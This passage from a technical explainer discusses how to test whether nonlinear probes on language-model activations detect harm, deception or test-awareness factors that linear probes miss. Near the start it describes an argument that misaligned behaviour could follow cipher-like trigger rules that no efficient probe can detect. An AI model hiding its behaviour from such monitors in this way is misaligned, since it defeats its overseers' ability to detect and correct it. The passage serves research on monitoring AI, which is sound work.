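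Datasets also label harm differently. ToxicChat counts the prompt "Show me some bikini wallpapers" as harmless, but the nonlinear probes trained on WildGuardMix flagged it. Oldfield and colleagues attribute most such false alarms to different standards for what a chatbot should allow, so some of the polynomial's apparent errors on new data are disagreements between labelers.

### Rules that no probe could learn

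In March 2026 Haralambiev argued that some misaligned behaviour could escape every efficient probe, linear or not. If the rule that decides when a model misbehaves looked as random as the output of a good cipher, no probe trained in a reasonable time could predict new cases better than chance. The cryptographic part of this argument rests on a standard assumption, but it is a very strong assumption that a model would learn such a rule. Haralambiev suggests that ordinary training could push models towards such rules, and admits that the complexity of real triggers is an open question. The argument also assumes that a probe can do no better than a detector that sees only the prompt. But a model that follows a rule has to work out whether the rule applies, and the result may be readable in its activations. The paper's experiments tested only linear probes on two small models, so they provide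 no evidence that nonlinear probes would fail.

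## How can a factor that linear probes miss be tested for?

If researchers have labels for a factor, they can check directly whether a nonlinear probe predicts it better than a linear one. Otherwise, they can only look for structure that covariance doesn't explain and then try to work out what that structure represents.

### A test with labels

Suppose a team has several thousand prompts labelled for some factor, and one activation per prompt. A reasonable test goes like this:

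1. Divide the prompts into training, validation and test sets. Keep different versions of the same prompt together, and reserve some whole topics for the test set.
2. Train a linear probe, a quadratic probe and a small neural network on the training set. Choose the layer and other settings on the validation set, then measure the AUC on the test set.
3. Compute a linear erasure such as *LEACE* from the training set alone, and apply it to all the activations.
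4. Train the same three kinds of probe on the edited activations.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with meaningless labels, to see how well the same procedure scores when there is nothing to find.

Step 2 tests whether a linear probe is missing something. The erasure makes a small nonlinear signal easier to see, because a strong linear signal would otherwise hide it.

| Linear probe, original activations | Nonlinear probes, after erasure | What it suggests |
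|---|---|---|
| Well above chance | Chance | The factor is linearly readable, and these probes find no other trace of it |
| Well above chance | Above chance | The activations hold the factor in several forms; step 2 shows whether the extra forms improve detection |
| Chance | Above chance | The linear probe is blind to a factor that the activations contain |
| Chance | Chance | The factor may be absent, too complex for these probes, or too hard to learn from this many examples |

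A null result from one nonlinear probe is weak evidence that a factor is absent. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested older methods for removing gender or race from BERT's activations, including several designed to stop nonlinear probes. Even after the best of these, some nonlinear probe could still predict the attribute 8 to 14 percentage points more accurately than chance.

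### Which nonlinear probe to use

The number of weights matters because a team rarely has more than a few thousand labelled examples. For activations with 4,096 numbers, the options compare as follows.

| Probe | Weights |
|---|---|
| Linear | about 4,100 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | about 41,000 |
| Quadratic, rank 64 | about 262,000 |
| Quadratic, unrestricted | about 8.4 million |

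The rank-64 form uses 64 squared projections, like the quadratic part of Oldfield and colleagues' classifier.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, from May 2026, gives a theoretical reason to try polynomials. It starts with two models that produce identical output scores on every input. Each model computes its scores by multiplying its last activation by a matrix. If that matrix has full column rank, the scores determine the activation, so each model's activations are a linear function of the other's. With a bias in the output layer, the relation becomes

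h′ = Ah + b

where A is an invertible matrix. The coordinates of an activation are therefore partly arbitrary, and a good family of probes shouldn't depend on them. For any probe on h, the family should contain one that gives the same scores on h′.

The paper also requires the family to be a finite-dimensional linear space, so every probe in it is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite list of functions. It proves that the only such families, apart from the one containing only zero, are the polynomials up to some degree. With a single coordinate, for example, shifting x² gives (x + b)² = x² + 2bx + b², which is still a weighted sum of x², x and a constant, but shifting |x| moves its kink, and no finite list of functions can produce a kink at every possible position.

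One of the paper's experiments gives a good reason not to hand-pick a few products of coordinates. A probe restricted to 50 products failed completely when the researchers changed the coordinates but kept the same list of products, while a full quadratic probe could be rewritten exactly in the new coordinates.

But the theorem doesn't rule out small neural networks. A network with 10 hidden units can absorb any change of coordinates into its first layer. It falls outside the theorem only because the sum of two such networks generally needs 20 hidden units. Low-rank quadratic probes fall outside it for the same reason. Also, the symmetry holds only for the last layer, while safety probes often read a middle one.

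In one experiment, researchers tested for whether a subject and a verb agree in number, which depends on the product of a feature of each word. They trained 30 linear probes on each word and combined the 60 scores in three ways.

| Model | Linear | Unrestricted quadratic | Rank-one quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

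The numbers are AUCs. The rank-one probe uses a single product of two weighted sums, plus linear terms. The unrestricted probe overfitted even with only 60 inputs, reaching an AUC of at least 0.995 on the training data. Probes trained on the two full activations scored 20 to 32 points lower than the rank-one probe.

If a team can guess which simpler factors make up the one it wants, it should probably train a linear probe for each and multiply their scores. The paper does this for a label that is true when a model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, which is an XOR of risk and refusal. Combining the two scores linearly gave an AUC of 0.906, and including their product raised it to 0.976. (The linear combination could do so well only because the data were unbalanced in some way.)

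### Why an erased label can come back

A nonlinear probe that succeeds after linear erasure may not have found a new factor. In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, Steier (2026) studied networks that predict the properties of molecules. Steier subtracted the part of each molecule's activation that could be predicted linearly from its chemical composition, then tried to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, from what remained. Steier scored the predictions with R², the share of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the mean.

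Ridge regression, a linear method, had an R² of about −0.003 on all six models. Gradient-boosted trees, a flexible nonlinear method, had an R² of 0.68 to 0.95. Steier attributes this difference to the subtraction removing only the linear trace of composition and leaving nonlinear ones.

For example, suppose a quantity c is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an activation has the coordinates c, c² and c³. Subtracting the best linear prediction from c leaves

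0, c² − c + 1/6 and c³ − 0.9c + 0.2

None of these coordinates has any covariance with c. But the second determines how far c is from ½, and the third nearly always determines which side of ½ it is on, so a nonlinear probe can recover c almost perfectly. A linear probe on the original activation could have recovered c from the first coordinate alone.

Steier recommends using only linear probes on activations edited in this way. This suits Steier's purpose of measuring what remains linearly readable about other properties, but it would not work for this test, because the edit is designed to leave a linear probe for the erased label near chance. Comparing linear and nonlinear probes on the original activations avoids this problem. In the example, the linear probe is already perfect on those activations, so the nonlinear trace adds nothing to what that probe finds.

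Yes/no labels are less prone to this. Every function of a variable z that is always 0 or 1 is linear in z, because z² = z. If a factor only adds a fixed vector to the activation, and the noise doesn't depend on the factor, linear erasure removes all trace of it. So if a nonlinear signal survives, the factor changes something besides the average, such as the spread, or the label may be a cut-off on a graded quantity, such as how harmful a request is, which the model stores in several forms.

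The erasure must use only the training data. If we fit it on all the prompts, the two classes have equal means overall. Any difference between their means in the training set then implies an opposite difference in the test set, so a probe that learns it does worse than chance there. Steier measured a mild version of this problem. Fitting the subtraction separately within each training set raised the average R² for another property by about 0.04.

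### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A probe with more weights than training examples can fit its training data perfectly even if the labels mean nothing. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) had this problem, with 100 prompts and 8,192 numbers per activation. For each layer, it reran the entire procedure, including the choice of settings, 200 times with shuffled labels. The accuracy with the real labels had to exceed what the shuffled runs produced. For the test described here, each rerun should also repeat the erasure, which depends on the labels.

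Shuffling shows whether a score could be luck, but not whether the probe has learned a shortcut that also works on the test set. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a test for one such shortcut. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

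| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a memorisation task. The large network was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe at the real task but far better at memorising, so its slight advantage isn't evidence of nonlinear structure. Shrinking the network's hidden layer raised selectivity, but dropout, a popular way to prevent overfitting, did not do so consistently.

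*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task is unlike real language because it treats a word such as "love" as always a noun or always a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped sharply when the probes used activations from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same activations.

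Researchers now design the control around the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe predicted success from a model's hidden states, but it could have scored well by detecting only a state's position. One control shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results outperformed this control, with an average AUC difference of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. For a harm probe, the obvious shortcut is topic, so a team could give every topic a random label and measure how well each probe learns those labels.

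### How to divide the data

Many safety datasets contain pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. If a random split puts one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe has been trained on almost the same activation with the opposite label. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) found that splitting pairs this way reduced a probe's accuracy at one layer to 24.4%, far below chance. Keeping both members of each pair in the same set raised it to 56%.

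Exact duplicates have the opposite effect. *PRISM* (2026) audited a published probe meant to detect whether a model is aware of being tested, and found that 194 of its 685 positive test examples also appeared in the training set. The probe's accuracy was 95.1%, but a classifier that only counted words in the same sentences scored 96.5%, relying mostly on words like "test" and "hypothetical". Any probe, linear or not, should beat such a baseline before we attribute its accuracy to the activations.

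Holding out whole topics for testing guards against some shortcuts, but not against a second factor that always accompanies the label. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a model dealt with allies and rivals. With allies, the true answer was always the answer the model was supposed to give, so training a probe on either label produced the same probe. With rivals, the two labels disagreed, and a truth probe trained only on allies could rank answers in the wrong order. Training on both kinds of trial fixed this.

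When the factor is itself an XOR, the training set should contain all four combinations of its two inputs, and the test set should have new topics. In the earlier example, whether an answer is wrong depends on the true answer and the model's answer. If the training data leave out one of the four combinations, a straight line can separate the remaining three correctly, so even a quadratic probe can fit them without learning the XOR.

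Yen also shows that a high AUC can be misleading when a team applies an existing probe to a small new dataset. When random directions were used to distinguish 108 claims of one kind from 62 of another, the middle 95% had AUCs between 0.09 and 0.91 at one layer. A probe trained on other data therefore needs an AUC well above 0.9 there to stand out from random directions.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

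A factor can be readable from the activations without affecting what the model does. *Legible Failures* (2026) looks for such cases by scoring probes only on questions that the model got wrong. If a probe can still read the correct answer on those questions, the activations contained information that the model didn't use.

To show that a model uses a factor, researchers usually delete the probe's direction from the activations and see whether performance falls. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this often fails to remove the factor. Suppose an activation stores a yes/no factor y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y as well as before. Performance collapses if the rest of the model uses the first coordinate and stays the same if it uses the second, but the activation still contains y in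 both cases.

Jiang deleted one direction from small models trained on artificial tasks, such as tracking whether a string has contained an even or odd number of ones. A new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. Jiang then kept deleting directions until new linear probes did no better than chance or a limit was reached, and compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. On two of the tasks, deleting the whole set removed 78% to 98% of the models' accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases. Deleting one direction had removed at most 4.9%, and deleting random directions removed at most 3.9%.

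In one training run, unlike the others, the model still solved the task after 23 deletions had reduced linear probes to chance accuracy. The model may not have needed the factor at that layer, or it may have used a nonlinear form of it that the deletions left in place. Jiang's method can't distinguish between these explanations, which limits its value for factors that linear probes miss.

If the parts of an XOR are stored linearly, editing them gives a cleaner test. Reversing one part reverses the XOR, but reversing both leaves it unchanged. A behaviour that depends on the XOR and not on the parts should therefore change when either part is reversed alone and return to normal when both are reversed.

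When the parts are unknown, a team could train a network to make the edit. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to turn each activation into a code, penalizing any dependence between the code and the label. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code and the label. Given the opposite label, the decoder ideally produces an activation in which only the labelled factor has changed. On Qwen2.5-7B, switching the label from toxic to non-toxic reduced the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.163 to 0.074. Adding a fixed vector instead reduced it to 0.076, though with slightly less fluent text, so the result doesn't show that the nonlinear part of the edit mattered. A test would be convincing if the nonlinear edit changed behaviour in ways that neither the best linear edit nor an edit trained on shuffled labels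 could.

### A search without labels

Without labels, it is natural to compare the activations with Gaussian data that have the same covariance matrix, since these have no structure beyond covariance. The team can whiten its activations, generate the same number of Gaussian vectors, and run identical calculations on both. One useful calculation is E[a²b²], the average of a²b² over samples for two whitened coordinates a and b, which is 1 for Gaussian data. With 100,000 independent samples, its standard error for a Gaussian pair is about 0.009, so a value of 1.1 would clearly not be due to chance.

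A fourth moment can miss some kinds of dependence. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is more general. It measures how similar each pair of inputs is in one variable, does the same for another variable, and checks whether inputs that are similar in one tend to be similar in the other. For n inputs, Akbari and colleagues give the estimate

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

where K and L are the tables of similarities and H subtracts the averages of their rows and columns. If the similarity of two numbers is just their product, HSIC is the squared covariance. If it is exp(−(x − x′)²/2), HSIC is zero only when the variables are independent.

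In the earlier example, two sources are each +1 or −1, and a 45-degree rotation mixes them. The covariance is zero for both the sources and the mixtures, but HSIC is zero for the sources and about 0.037 for the mixtures. To judge whether a value from real data is above chance, we can shuffle one variable many times and recompute HSIC each time. Shuffling also destroys any ordinary correlation, so this tests for higher-order dependence only if the variables are uncorrelated to begin with. If many tokens come from the same document, we should shuffle whole documents, since tokens within a document aren't independent.

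*Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) explains that, given enough data, an HSIC test will detect any dependence for which HSIC is above zero. Simai and colleagues point out that, in practice, the size of HSIC depends on the measure of similarity and on the distance at which two inputs stop counting as similar. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) shows that tests of this family also lose power as the number of dimensions grows, so testing pairs of components is better than testing whole activations. With 4,096 components there are 8.4 million pairs, and about 420,000 of them would pass a 5% threshold by chance, so the threshold has to be much stricter.

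ICA can then look for the directions behind the structure. Researchers should also run it on the Gaussian data, because a search through thousands of directions will find some with high kurtosis in any finite sample. They can interpret the components whose kurtosis is clearly higher than that of the Gaussian components, and test their labels on new text as Liu and Han did. A search that finds nothing doesn't rule out hidden directions, since some would take millions of activations to find.

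This route finds structure but doesn't show which structure matters for safety. A common word or a few unusually long activations are enough to make the data non-Gaussian, and a fourth moment or an HSIC value can't distinguish a component for deception from one for punctuation. Once inspection suggests that a component tracks something important, the team can label examples of it and run the test with labels.
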